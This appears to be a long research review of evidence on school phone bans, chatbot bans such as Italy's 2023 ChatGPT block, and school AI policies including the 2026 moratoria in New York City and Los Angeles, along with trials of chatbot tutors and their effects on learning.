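| Allcott and colleagues, high school maths | Same | About +0.9 |
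| Allcott and colleagues, middle schools | Same | About −0.5 |
| Harvard's Center for Education Policy Research | Pouches against similar schools without them | About +0.3 a year |
| Figlio and Özek, Florida | Heavy-use against light-use schools under one ban | +0.6 |

### Why the results differ between countries

Studies outside the United States have often found larger gains. Lichand, Moreno-Louzada and colleagues (2026), in *The Educational Impacts of School Phone Bans*, studied a ban across Rio de Janeiro's city schools. Test scores in middle schools that had been lax rose by 0.06 standard deviations, a little over two percentile points, compared with middle schools that already had strict rules. Studies in Spain and Norway also found benefits, although in Norway only girls' grades improved. A Swedish study from 2020 found no benefits.

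The strongest design comes from India, where Alp Sungu and co-authors ran what The Hechinger Report describes as the only randomised trial so far. It covered about 17,000 students at ten colleges in Odisha. The researchers randomly chose, by field of study, which students had to put their phones in wooden cubbyholes before class. Those students earned higher grades, and the weakest students gained the most. Because assignment was random, the groups should have been alike at the start, so the researchers did not need to assume that they would otherwise have followed parallel trends.

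The trial is harder to apply to a school in Ohio. The participants were adults in college, the rule applied only during lectures, and the outcome was course grades, not a standardised test. The classrooms also had few laptops or tablets, so taking away phones may have removed every digital distraction. American pupils usually have a laptop in front of them, and Figlio said that they often switch to messaging, games or social media on it. Brian Jacob, who co-wrote the national study, suspects the same thing. He also said in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Lockable phone pouches in schools improve student well-being over time* (2026) that pupils may have gone back to passing notes and daydreaming. The laptop explanation fits Sweden, where schools used computers heavily long before smartphones, but several other explanations fit too.

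In the oldest well-known study, from 2016, Louis-Philippe Beland and Richard Murphy found that bans in English schools had raised exam scores, mainly for low-achieving pupils, with no change for high achievers. India's results show the same pattern, which makes sense if stronger pupils are better at ignoring a phone. But the national American study found no consistent pattern by earlier achievement or poverty, and boys gained more than girls in Florida, while the reverse was true in Norway. With so many subgroups, some differences will appear by chance, and none is a firm basis for policy yet.

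Schools' earlier phone rules probably explain more. Moving from no rule to a strict one is a bigger change than moving from "keep it out of sight" to a pouch, and most American schools that bought pouches made the smaller move. The Florida estimate also probably misses part of the effect, because the light-use schools were under the ban too, and the method subtracts any improvement they made from the result.

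Results also vary with how long schools are studied and when they adopted their bans. Florida's gains appeared only in the second year, so a one-year study would have recorded the suspensions and missed the benefit. The American data cover at most three years after adoption, and the schools observed longest may not be typical. Schools that adopted pouches in 2025 had slightly better scores in their first year, while those that adopted them in 2023 had slightly worse ones. Dee suggested to Education Week (2026) that people are now more likely to see phone bans as in their own interest. That may be true, but pupils at the 2025 schools were the ones whose well-being fell.

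### Are the costs of the change worth paying?

Pouches work for keeping pupils off their phones in lessons, and teachers are far happier with them, but schools should expect little improvement in test scores, at least for the first few years.

Thomas Kane, who led the Harvard study, argues that even a tiny gain is worth having because a pouch costs only about $25, while tutoring that raises scores by much more can cost thousands of dollars per pupil. This is reasonable if the gain is real, but it leaves out the burden of enforcement on teachers and on the pupils they discipline. The English evidence on staff workload is more favourable. *School smartphone bans save time but don't improve student mental health* (Setionago, 2026) describes research in *BMJ Mental Health* which found that restricting phones may save staff time and money, without meaningfully improving pupils' quality of life.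 So a ban can be worth adopting for the staff's sake even if pupils' scores and moods hardly change.

Schools also have some control over the harm a ban does. Charles Longshore, then an assistant principal at a middle school in Alabama, told Chalkbeat that his school did not suspend pupils for breaking its phone rule. Staff kept the phone until a parent collected it. Discipline improved, and the number of pupils he sent to summer school fell from about 80 in the year before the ban to 20 in the summer of 2025, while state test scores did not change much. This is one school without a comparison group, and other things may have changed too. Still, suspending pupils for using phones makes them miss the lessons the rule was meant to protect, and a school can avoid that from the first day.

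The main benefit of bans may also lie outside test scores. In *National study of school cell phone bans shows benefits are not immediate* (Zaske, 2026), Matthew Gentzkow, who also worked on the national study, said that pupils may be talking and playing more at lunch and between lessons, and that some learning may not show up in tests. Parents seem to agree. In the Gallup survey, they expected pouches to help mental health more than test scores. On balance, parents supported pouches, and pupils opposed them by about the same margin.

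### Why a school can lock a phone away

Phones are unusually easy to restrict because they are physical objects. A pupil normally carries one, staff can see it, and a cheap pouch can hold it for the school day, about seven hours. A school also has authority over children that an employer does not have over adults. Schools lose little by enforcing the rule, since most lessons do not need a phone.

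Locking up phones, however, does not cut pupils off from what they use them for, since a school laptop can open many of the same sites. Bans also don't apply at home, where Figlio points out that phones could still be doing most of their damage, through lost sleep and rushed homework. Only parents or the companies that run the services can do much about that. Meta recently agreed in a legal settlement to limit minors' access to its apps outside school hours, and Harvard's Center for Education Policy Research wants states to press other platforms to do the same, because otherwise pupils can switch to those platforms.

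## What happens to use when a chatbot is banned?

Banning a chatbot reduces its use, but many people keep using it and some of them hide that they do. The evidence is thinner than for phones, which teachers can see pupils using. Researchers can rarely observe chatbot use directly, so most have inferred it from the work people produce or asked people what they do, or would do, under a ban.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

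In March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see other people's chat histories and personal information. Italy's data protection authority then ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and on 31 March the company blocked access from Italian internet addresses. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that the order came without warning and for privacy reasons, not economic ones. The ban is a useful natural experiment because nobody had time to prepare for it.

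Italy's order against ChatGPT applied to the supplier, so office workers who kept using the chatbot did not breach it. The episode is therefore evidence of how people respond to losing a chatbot, not of whether they obey a rule against using one. Many users got around the block within days, so studies of the ban probably understate the effect of losing ChatGPT completely.

Three of these studies used difference-in-differences to compare programmers in Italy with programmers in nearby countries. Their data came from GitHub, a website where developers store and work together on code, and where anyone can see activity on public projects.

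Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, were the first to report, less than three weeks after Italy's ban began. They followed more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France, and concluded that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. They measured output narrowly, as the chance that a developer published a release (a finished version of a program that others can download) on a given day. That chance averaged 2.4%, and the ban cut it by 1.2 percentage points. The fall appeared only among developers who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, and broader measures of their activity showed no clear change. Because a release is the last step in a longer job, some developers may have published only a few days late.

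Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the first paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison countries, and separates developers by experience, measured by the age of their GitHub accounts. Among those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, the chance of producing anything on a given day rose by about 10% in the first two business days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The output of experienced developers hardly changed, although they resolved slightly fewer bug reports and other open tasks over the first four days. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been holding beginners back because it often wrote faulty code that they struggled to spot and repair. It may also have distracted them.

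Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached the opposite conclusion about beginners. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and matched the Italians with similar developers in the other two countries. Italian developers' output fell by 6.4% during the ban, then recovered. Among the quarter of developers with the newest accounts, it fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. More experienced developers showed no clear change.

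| Study | Period compared | What counted as output | Effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Two business days before and after | Publishing a release on a given day | Down about 50% |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Two business days before and after | Producing anything on a given day | Up about 5% overall, and about 10% for newer accounts |
| Bonabi and colleagues | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Number of new projects, code changes and proposed changes each week | Down 6.4% overall, and 15.2% for the newest accounts |

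### Why the estimates differ

Bonabi and colleagues think Kreitmeir and Raschky looked at too short a period, since software projects move through cycles of design, coding and testing that take weeks. That can't be the whole explanation, because the largest fall in Bonabi and colleagues' week-by-week results (about 8%) came in the first week of the ban, which covers the days when Kreitmeir and Raschky found a rise.

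The studies also define a beginner differently. An account opened in 2017 was six years old at the time of the ban, so Kreitmeir and Raschky's "less experienced" half includes many people who had been programming for years. The newest quarter in the later study is a much less experienced group. If anything, this makes the disagreement harder to explain, because real beginners should have suffered most from ChatGPT's mistakes and gained most from losing it.

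The choice of comparison countries may matter more. The ban's first working days fell in the week before Easter, when many Spaniards take time off. If Spanish developers slowed down that week, Italians would look busier by comparison even if nothing had changed for them. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no sign of seasonal effects in two GitHub activities that don't involve ChatGPT, but people do both rarely, so a seasonal dip could be hard to detect. Bonabi and colleagues adjusted for the number of working days in each country and left Spain out.

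The later study deserves more weight because it covers the whole ban and compares better-matched groups. The most likely effect is therefore a loss of several per cent while the ban lasted. The effect on beginners is less certain, because two careful teams studied the same ban with much the same data, and one found a gain and the other a loss.

### What investors and analysts did

Bertomeu and colleagues compared the stock market performance of 228 listed Italian firms with that of 228 similar firms elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, Italian firms in the industries most exposed to ChatGPT, such as information and professional services, underperformed by about 9%. Smaller and younger firms also did worse than larger and older ones. The Italian market as a whole showed no clear reaction.

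Four weeks without a chatbot is very unlikely to have destroyed 9% of a company's value. The exposed firms had not regained their lost value two months after ChatGPT came back, and Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban may have damaged investors' long-term confidence, perhaps because they feared more regulation. The 9% loss is therefore better evidence of what investors expected from regulators than of how much work the ban disrupted.

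The same team also compared financial analysts based in Italy with analysts in other countries who covered the same Italian company, so that news about the company affected both groups equally. The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), used tests for AI-written text and found that analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban. They also issued fewer earnings forecasts, and the effects were larger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI writing. This is the best evidence from Italy that the ban reduced use itself, although such tests sometimes mistake human writing for AI writing and AI writing for human writing.

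A one-month ban can show only what people lose in the short run. ChatGPT was four months old, and few people could have reorganised their work around it. Most also expected it to come back, so they had little reason to learn another way of working. A longer ban might have done more damage as projects fell behind, or less as people adapted. The size of the effect is also out of date, because chatbots now write far better code than they did in 2023. Losing them would set a developer back more, but blocking a single product would matter less because people could switch to a competitor the same day.

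### Telling people not to use it

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, ran a randomised experiment on telling workers not to use AI. In July 2023 they paid 720 people on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants, to summarise medical abstracts. They told some workers not to use AI, asked others to write "in your own words", and gave the rest no instruction. Separately, they made AI harder to use for some workers by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste.

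The researchers estimated use with a program they had trained to tell human summaries from AI ones. They also asked the workers afterwards whether they had used ChatGPT.

| What workers faced | Use estimated from the text | Use workers admitted |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction and no obstacle | 27.6% | 15.8% |
| A direct instruction only | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| A direct instruction, with the text shown as an image | 15.9% | 6.6% |
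| A direct instruction, with copy and paste disabled | 15.8% | 9.1% |

The instruction alone cut estimated use by less than four percentage points but admitted use by almost thirteen, so it affected reported use much more than actual use. Combining the instruction with an obstacle reduced use by over 40%. Each row covers only about 80 people, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the researchers also found concealment in a second check. They identified 31 workers who had almost certainly used AI, for instance because they finished impossibly fast or pasted in stray text from ChatGPT's web page. Only 11 of them admitted it.

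These were strangers doing one short task, with no career at stake and no threat of punishment. An employer's ban carries more weight, so it may stop more people, but it also gives those who continue a stronger reason to lie.

Workers who were told directly not to use AI also wrote summaries that kept fewer of the abstract's key terms, even when the summaries appeared to be their own work. This loss may have been acceptable to the researchers, who wanted human writing. An employer who cares only about the quality of the summary would have less reason to accept it.

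### Who obeys a ban

*Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?* (Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson, 2024) provides the fullest evidence on who obeys a ban. Its survey covered 595 students at NHH Norwegian School of Economics, a highly selective business school, between November 2023 and April 2024. The students answered anonymously during lectures, mostly for compulsory courses, so the sample was not limited to people who had chosen subjects that suit AI.

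Each student read about an imaginary eight-week course on environmental policy. The professor explicitly allowed ChatGPT during coursework in one version and explicitly forbade it in the other. The researchers assigned the versions at random, separately among men and women. Students then rated how likely they were to use ChatGPT throughout the course on a five-point scale, and "likely" and "very likely" counted as intending to use it. The researchers also varied whether the final exam was in person or at home, which made little difference.

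| | Professor allows ChatGPT | Professor forbids it | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who intended to use it | 87.3% | 66.7% | About 21 points |
| Women who intended to use it | 82.8% | 45.6% | About 37 points |

When the professor allowed ChatGPT, the gap between the shares of men and women who intended to use it was 4.5 percentage points, small enough to be due to chance. Under the ban, the gap was 21 points. Two-thirds of the men still intended to use ChatGPT after reading that the professor had forbidden it.

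Women with the highest admission grades reduced their intended use the most, while men responded in much the same way at every grade level. This part of the result is less secure because only 328 students gave a valid admission grade, and 145 of them were women. Splitting those women into five grade bands and two versions of the course leaves about 15 in each group. The researchers also had not planned this analysis before collecting the data.

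The researchers tested whether students' attitudes explained why men and women responded differently to the ban. Men were less likely than women to think that using AI for assignments was cheating, more likely to enjoy using it, and more likely to keep trying when the first answer was poor. But adjusting for these differences did not change the size of the gap. The researchers suspect that women were more inclined to follow rules and trust the professor's judgement, and that the top female students cared more about how their professors saw them.

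Students who obey a ban may be at a disadvantage when they look for work. In a separate experiment, Carvajal and colleagues asked 1,143 Norwegian managers to rate imaginary graduates for a first job. Women with top grades scored 7.6% higher if their profile listed skill with generative AI, while men got no such increase. A ban that keeps top women from practising could hold back the students whom employers would reward most for the skill. This step of the argument is weaker than the others, because a student who obeys a ban in one course can still learn to use a chatbot elsewhere.

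### How far to trust stated intentions

The Norwegian students said what they would do in a hypothetical course, and had nothing to gain or lose by their answers. Some may have said they would obey the ban because that is the respectable answer, and women may have felt this pressure more than men. If so, the ban would change women's answers more than their behaviour, as seems to have happened with the workers on Prolific.

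Carvajal and colleagues reply that the survey was anonymous, and that embarrassment could explain their results only if it affected top female students much more than other women. They also cite research in which people's choices in hypothetical cases matched their real ones. The argument about embarrassment is not very convincing, since their own explanation is that top female students care more about what professors think of them. Such students may well give the approved answer in a survey too. Women probably do comply more, but the true gap could be smaller than 21 points.

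NHH published clear guidelines on AI in December 2023, partway through the survey. Among students surveyed before then, men were more likely than women to say they used AI "all the time", but this gap had disappeared among those surveyed afterwards. This fits the idea that women had been waiting for permission, but the later group was small and included different students.

An American survey found an even larger response to a ban. Contractor and Reyes (2025), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, asked students at Middlebury College, a selective college in Vermont, how likely they would be to use AI under four different policies. With no restrictions, 52.5% said they would probably use it, compared with 13.3% under a ban. Every student rated all four policies in the same question, which encourages people to give a different answer for each. The Norwegian students saw only one policy, so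 their answers are probably a better guide to the size of the effect. Neither survey tracked students' AI use in a real course.

Some Middlebury students called bans unfair because students who obey them fall behind those who use AI secretly. Contractor and Reyes share this concern and cite a Dartmouth College survey in which about 40% of undergraduates felt they had to use AI on work outside class because so many of their peers did.

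### Secret use and official exceptions

For *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 39 blind and low-vision people who worked in software, mostly in 2024. Eight worked for companies that banned generative AI altogether, and five of the eight admitted using it secretly. Three people described using it on a personal laptop so that nothing would appear on the company's machines.

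A ban is harder on blind programmers than on their sighted colleagues, because they may have to listen to code line by line to find an error that a sighted programmer could see at a glance. One participant said that finding one mistake in a thousand lines could take a day, and that ChatGPT found a missing bracket on line 998. Others used AI to describe diagrams and screenshots that colleagues sent them without any text. Some said they broke the ban only when they had no other way to do a task.

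Secrecy also makes the tool more dangerous for them. Participants said it was harder for them than for sighted colleagues to catch an AI system's mistakes, and that they sometimes had to ask someone to check its answers. Asking for that help is difficult for someone who is breaking a ban. Cha and colleagues recommend that employers treat AI as a possible accommodation for disabled staff instead of imposing the same restriction on everyone.

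Five out of eight is not a reliable estimate of the overall rate, because the researchers found participants through their own contacts, mailing lists and personal referrals. The interviews are better evidence of why enforcement fails. One participant, who sometimes managed other employees, had "turned a blind eye" to secret use several times and expected to do so again, as long as people seemed responsible and their work improved. When managers quietly ignore a ban, whether it is enforced depends on which manager a worker has.

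Some institutions make exceptions openly, and these can favour senior people. In January 2026 Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, acting head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had uploaded sensitive government documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. CISA's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), barred most of its employees from the tool. MeriTalk's *CISA Confirms Acting Director Used ChatGPT Under Short Term Exception* quoted the agency as saying that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place", and that the use was "short-term and limited". The documents concerned contracts and were not classified, but were labelled "for official use only", according to SC Media's *CISA acting director reportedly uploaded sensitive documents to ChatGPT*. The uploads set off several automated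 security warnings, and the department began investigating whether they had caused harm. Senator Charles Grassley wrote to the agency about them.

An exception can make sense, because someone has to try a tool before an institution can decide whether to approve it. In this case, the permission and the warnings also left a record that secret use on a home computer would not have. But an exception based on rank gives access to the people who handle some of the most sensitive documents, and it signals to everyone else that the risk is acceptable for their boss. One case can't show how common such exceptions are, but in the large Melbourne survey, high earners were more likely than other staff to admit breaking AI policies.

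### Who is left using the chatbot

A ban discourages use because getting round it takes effort, users risk punishment, and some people are uncomfortable breaking a rule. People stop if these deterrents outweigh the chatbot's value to them. In the experiments and surveys of students and online workers, the share of would-be users who still used AI, or said they would, ranged from about a quarter to nearly nine-tenths. The share was highest among online workers who were told not to use AI but faced no obstacle to using it.

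People who stop using a banned chatbot differ from those who continue. Some had little use for it, and others take rules seriously. If equal numbers of men and women took the imaginary Norwegian course, men would make up 51% of those intending to use ChatGPT if the professor allowed it and 59% if the professor banned it. The same sorting probably happens in offices. If the people who obey a ban are also more careful with confidential data, the use that remains will be riskier on average. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would help explain why AI users at organisations with bans were so likely to report breaking rules.

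The burden on people who obey also grows as others ignore the ban. An honest student or employee loses little when few people cheat, but looks slow when most do, and so has more reason to join in. An unenforced ban may therefore weaken over time. Enforcement, such as restricting access on devices or supervising work, protects the people who obey as well as catching those who don't. No study has yet followed a chatbot ban in a school or firm long enough to measure how quickly compliance declines.

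## What have schools done about chatbots?

The two largest school districts in the United States blocked ChatGPT within weeks of its release and lifted the blocks within months. In September 2026 both began one-year bans on generative AI, covering most pupils in New York City and all pupils in Los Angeles. Randomised trials suggest that a chatbot can help or harm learning, depending mainly on whether it leaves the thinking to the pupil. A school can influence this through the tools it supplies, but has little control over what pupils use at home.

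### Blocked, then welcomed

Los Angeles Unified, the second-largest US school district, blocked ChatGPT in December 2022. New York City blocked it on its own devices and networks in January 2023, and Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon did the same, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). New York's main worry was cheating. *New York City Does About-Face on ChatGPT in Schools* (Klein, 2023) reports that the district added ChatGPT to a list of restricted sites that already included Netflix, Roblox and YouTube.

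New York's school district reversed its policy after about four months. David Banks, then the schools chancellor, wrote in May 2023 that "knee-jerk fear" had led the district to overlook what the technology could do for pupils, who would need to understand it at work. He pointed to a middle school in Queens where teachers had planned lessons with ChatGPT, checked the accuracy of its answers and debated its ethics. In August the Los Angeles superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, said his district was also considering a more permissive policy.

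Banks based his case on one school's use of the chatbot and cited no measurement of the block's effects. His article also did not make clear whether the district would keep restricting ChatGPT in some form. Klein asked the district, but it did not reply before publication.

### Three years of local decisions

New York had no citywide guidance for almost three years after that, and some schools wrote their own. In 2023 the city started reviewing products for privacy and security, but Chalkbeat reported that the review covered tools under contract and not free ones. A principal therefore needed approval to buy an AI tutor, while a class could use a free chatbot without any review.

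Los Angeles had firmer rules. Pupils could use approved AI tools if they were at least 13, had completed lessons on digital citizenship and had read the district's policy on responsible use, a spokesperson told K-12 Dive. The district also launched its own AI platform, Ed, in March 2024, but it later failed (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*). About three months after the launch, AllHere, the start-up that built Ed's chatbot, put most of its staff on unpaid leave, and the district switched the chatbot off.

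New York published its first citywide guidance on 24 March 2026 and asked for comments until 8 May. New York City Public Schools (2026) described it as a "traffic light". The guidance allowed green uses, such as brainstorming lesson plans, and forbade red ones, such as grading, counselling and monitoring behaviour. Yellow uses, such as translating materials for pupils learning English, needed a trained person to check the output first. According to Mills Rodrigo, almost all use by pupils was yellow, which left the decision to individual teachers. The guidance did not settle whether pupils could use AI for homework or use personal accounts, the questions teachers most needed answered.

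Parents' groups had been organising since the previous autumn, and a petition for a two-year pause had about 1,500 signatures when the guidance appeared. In June, 29 of the 51 members of the City Council signed a letter arguing that the city had not involved parents and teachers enough or dealt with pupils' privacy, according to GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026). Critics also objected to the city's advisory council on AI, which included people from Google, OpenAI and other companies that hoped to sell to the schools. The new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark", and the city froze purchases of educational software for nearly two months over the summer.

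### The moratoria of September 2026

On 2 September 2026, eight days before term began, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on "student-facing" generative AI, meaning software that pupils use themselves. It applies from 2-K, the city's programme for two-year-olds, to 8th grade (roughly age 14). The moratorium covers nearly 600,000 pupils, or two-thirds of enrolment, according to the Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The city also barred companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or confidant, in every grade.

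High schools can use generative AI in career courses and in five pilot programmes, which can include at most 50,000 pupils, or about 17% of those in high school. A school may enter no more than five classes, a trained teacher must supervise, and each pupil can take part in only one pilot. Pupils can use Quill, which helps them analyse texts and support claims with evidence, for up to 15 minutes a week, or about nine hours over a 36-week school year. They can use Edia, a maths coach, for up to 20 minutes a week in class, and it may not set homework. The other three pilots involve activities designed by teachers and a semester-long project. All high school pupils must also complete two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works and where it goes wrong.

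New York City Public Schools lets teachers use approved AI tools to plan lessons and translate materials, but not to grade work or decide which pupils pass or move up a year. The policy exempts assistive technology for disabled pupils and lets pupils learning English keep the tools they need.

Los Angeles announced its own ban later the same day, at the first meeting of a committee the school board had created to recommend an AI policy. The ban surprised even the board members on the committee. Dale's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* describes how parents who had come to demand a moratorium rewrote their speeches at the podium to thank the district.

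| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils covered | Nearly 600,000, up to 8th grade | About 378,000, in all grades |
| High school pupils | Five capped pilots, career courses and lessons about AI | No access to generative AI on district devices |
| Main method | Switching off AI features in 38 products and reviewing new purchases | Web filter on district devices and accounts |
| Next decision | Advisory coalition reports in April 2027 | Committee recommends a policy by the end of the school year |

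The Los Angeles rule is simpler to apply because the filter works the same way in every school. New York's rule is more selective but leaves schools more to interpret. City officials gave no clear way to enforce it, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani said much of the work would fall to teachers and principals, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026). Michael Mulgrew, the head of the teachers' union, objected that schools would have to find out afterward whether the products they used were allowed.

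### Home accounts and built-in AI

Neither ban stops a pupil from writing an essay with a chatbot on a personal phone. Los Angeles officials told Dale that the district had no rule against using AI on personal devices for schoolwork and no way to prevent it, although its filter still applies when pupils log in to their district account on a home computer. New York's guidance doesn't address AI use outside school in detail, and Samuels said that schools would need parents' help. Teachers therefore have the same problem with homework as in 2023, but chatbots are now much more capable.

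The bans are also hard to apply to AI inside software that schools already use. New York said it was disabling AI features in 38 products but did not publish a list. A city adviser named the publisher HMH's reading curriculum as one of them, but a company spokesperson said the curriculum had no student-facing AI. Amira, a digital reading tutor that 222 schools were using, depends on AI much more heavily. The city will drop any product whose maker can't switch the AI off, but it has not explained how it will check. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, says that even the predictive text in some email programs now runs on generative AI, and he expects arguments over borderline cases.

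Many schools that had signed contracts for Google's classroom software got its Gemini chatbot before they had decided whether to have it. Google turned Gemini on for many pupils at schools using the software in August 2026. It had announced the change in June, and administrators could switch Gemini off, but Education Week reported that the new principal of a high school in Plymouth, Ohio, found out from a news story. Ohio requires every district to have a policy on when pupils may use AI.

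Schools have had even more difficulty controlling Google Search, which answers many queries with an AI summary and offers a chatbot called AI Mode. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns on children and technology, tested the two features on 180 homework assignments, and they completed all of them. At the time, neither schools nor parents could turn the features off. Three-quarters of American children aged 9 to 17 use AI summaries in search results, according to a Common Sense Media survey cited by PBS. Los Angeles at first told pupils not to interact with the summaries, but this was hard to follow because they appear at the top of the page. It has since reportedly used another company's app to block them (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?*).

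Google changed its terms on 3 November. Gemini will stay off for school accounts until an administrator turns it on, but schools that refuse the AI tools will also lose Google Search, according to ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026). LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* (2026) reported that the change is due to start in January. A Google vice-president wrote that schools "should have control over AI in their classrooms". Kelly Gonez, who chairs the Los Angeles committee, accused the company of holding districts "hostage". Mamdani and others accused it of pressuring schools to use AI, according to CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* (2026).

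Google has switched to leaving Gemini off until a school asks for it, a change critics wanted. But a district that wants search without AI must now find another supplier or block the AI features itself, and Google is by far the largest provider of educational technology to American schools.

### Supplying a chatbot instead

Some governments decided that pupils would use chatbots anyway and offered them one designed for schools. New South Wales blocked ChatGPT in its state schools in early 2023, as New York did, but then built a replacement. The state's education department began testing NSWEduChat in 16 schools in early 2024, extended the trial to about 50, and opened the chatbot to state school pupils from Year 5 (about age 10 or 11) in October 2025. The department runs the chatbot, restricts it to topics suitable for school, and has designed it to ask guiding questions instead of writing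 pupils' essays for them.

Estonia chose to work with commercial suppliers. In February 2025 its government announced AI Leap, a programme to give some 20,000 pupils in the 10th and 11th grades access to AI tools from that September and to train about 3,000 teachers. OpenAI was one of the first partners. The programme takes its name from Tiger Leap, which brought computers and the internet to Estonian schools in the late 1990s.

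Both programmes give schools the contract they lack when pupils use personal accounts. Teachers can also assume that everyone in the class has the same tool, and poorer pupils don't have to use a weaker free version. But neither government can tell from the number of accounts whether the approved chatbot has replaced consumer ones. A pupil may use the school's chatbot in class because the teacher asks them to, and ChatGPT at home because it will write the essay for them. The features that make a school chatbot better for learning may also make it less appealing to a pupil with a deadline the next morning.

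A useful evaluation would therefore ask pupils about all the AI they use and test what they can do without it. The best trials of chatbots and learning have used tests taken without AI.

### How the design of a chatbot affects learning

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and pupils solved practice problems and then sat an exam on the same material without notes or AI.

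The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three ways of practising. Some pupils had only their notes and textbooks. Others had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The rest had a tutor based on the same model, which was instructed to give hints instead of answers. Teachers had supplied the tutor with the correct solution to each problem and the mistakes pupils commonly make.

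Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than those with only books, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17% lower than the books-only group, and the tutor group scored about the same as the books-only group.

The ordinary chatbot let pupils finish problems without learning to solve them, often by just asking for the answer. They didn't think they had learned less, so pupils cannot be relied on to notice the harm and stop. The tutor did not lower exam scores, but it did not raise them either, despite the very large gain during practice. GPT-4 often got these problems wrong, which a current model would rarely do, but better answers would probably make copying more tempting without making it less harmful.

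Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, studied whether students could learn to use a chatbot better by themselves. He built an assistant for an econometrics course at a selective university in Chile, using lecture notes, problem sets and exams from ten earlier semesters. Any student could open it in the free version of ChatGPT. He then ran two randomised trials in the course in the second half of 2025, each with about 300 students.

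Before the midterm exam, a randomly chosen third of the students received three messages encouraging them to use the assistant. The share who reported using it rose by 11 percentage points, but midterm results did not improve. Before the final exam, half of the students, chosen in a new random draw, received three emails that suggested asking the assistant for step-by-step reasoning, practice questions and feedback, and told them to check its answers.

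Students who received the advice scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the final exam, enough to move someone from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile. They were also 12 percentage points more likely to pass. The gains came on open questions that required structured reasoning, with no detectable effect on multiple-choice questions. Gallegos also found that students who received the advice were 10 percentage points more likely to use the assistant like a tutor.

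The study had fewer than 300 students, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere between nearly zero and about 0.4. Gallegos designed the assistant he evaluated, though he registered his plans in advance. Some students passed the advice on to friends in the comparison group, which would make the measured effect smaller than the real one. Three emails cost almost nothing to send, so even a much smaller gain would be worth having.

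A World Bank team led by De Simone tested a more intensive approach in Nigeria in 2024. Secondary pupils used a GPT-4 chatbot to practise English in a six-week, teacher-guided after-school programme. Their results in the team's final test rose by about 0.3 standard deviations. The comparison group had no after-school sessions, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from that of extra lessons with a teacher.

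At Harvard, Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared a purpose-built AI tutor with well-taught physics classes. Students learned about twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. The trial covered only two lessons, with tests straight afterwards, and its participants were exceptionally strong students.

| Trial | What pupils or students had | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey, high school maths | Ordinary chatbot for practice | 17% lower than with books only |
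| Turkey, high school maths | Tutor that gave hints | About the same as with books only |
| Chile, university econometrics | Encouragement to use a course assistant | No clear change |
| Chile, university econometrics | Advice on how to study with it | 0.21 standard deviations higher |
| Nigeria, secondary school English | Chatbot and teacher after school | About 0.3 standard deviations higher |

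These gains are far larger than the effect of phone pouches on test scores, but the comparison makes chatbots look better than they should, because the trials were short and tested material that pupils had just practised, while the phone studies used general state tests at thousands of schools. The trials agree more on the direction of the effects than on their size. Access to a chatbot alone did nothing for exam results or made them worse, and the gains came when a teacher, the software or a set of instructions made students work through problems themselves. None of the five results in the table comes from primary school pupils, who are a large share of those covered by New York's ban.

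### Changing what counts towards a grade

The Turkish experiment also shows why homework marks have become unreliable. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did much better than their classmates on practice work but worse in the exam, so a teacher who graded only the practice work would have given them higher marks.

Trying to spot AI writing is a poor solution. In *A Real-World Test of Artificial Intelligence Infiltration of a University Examinations System*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) submitted GPT-4 answers to take-home psychology exams at the University of Reading under the names of 33 invented students. The markers, who didn't know about the test, failed to flag 94% of the GPT-4 answers, and these answers earned higher grades on average than those of real students.

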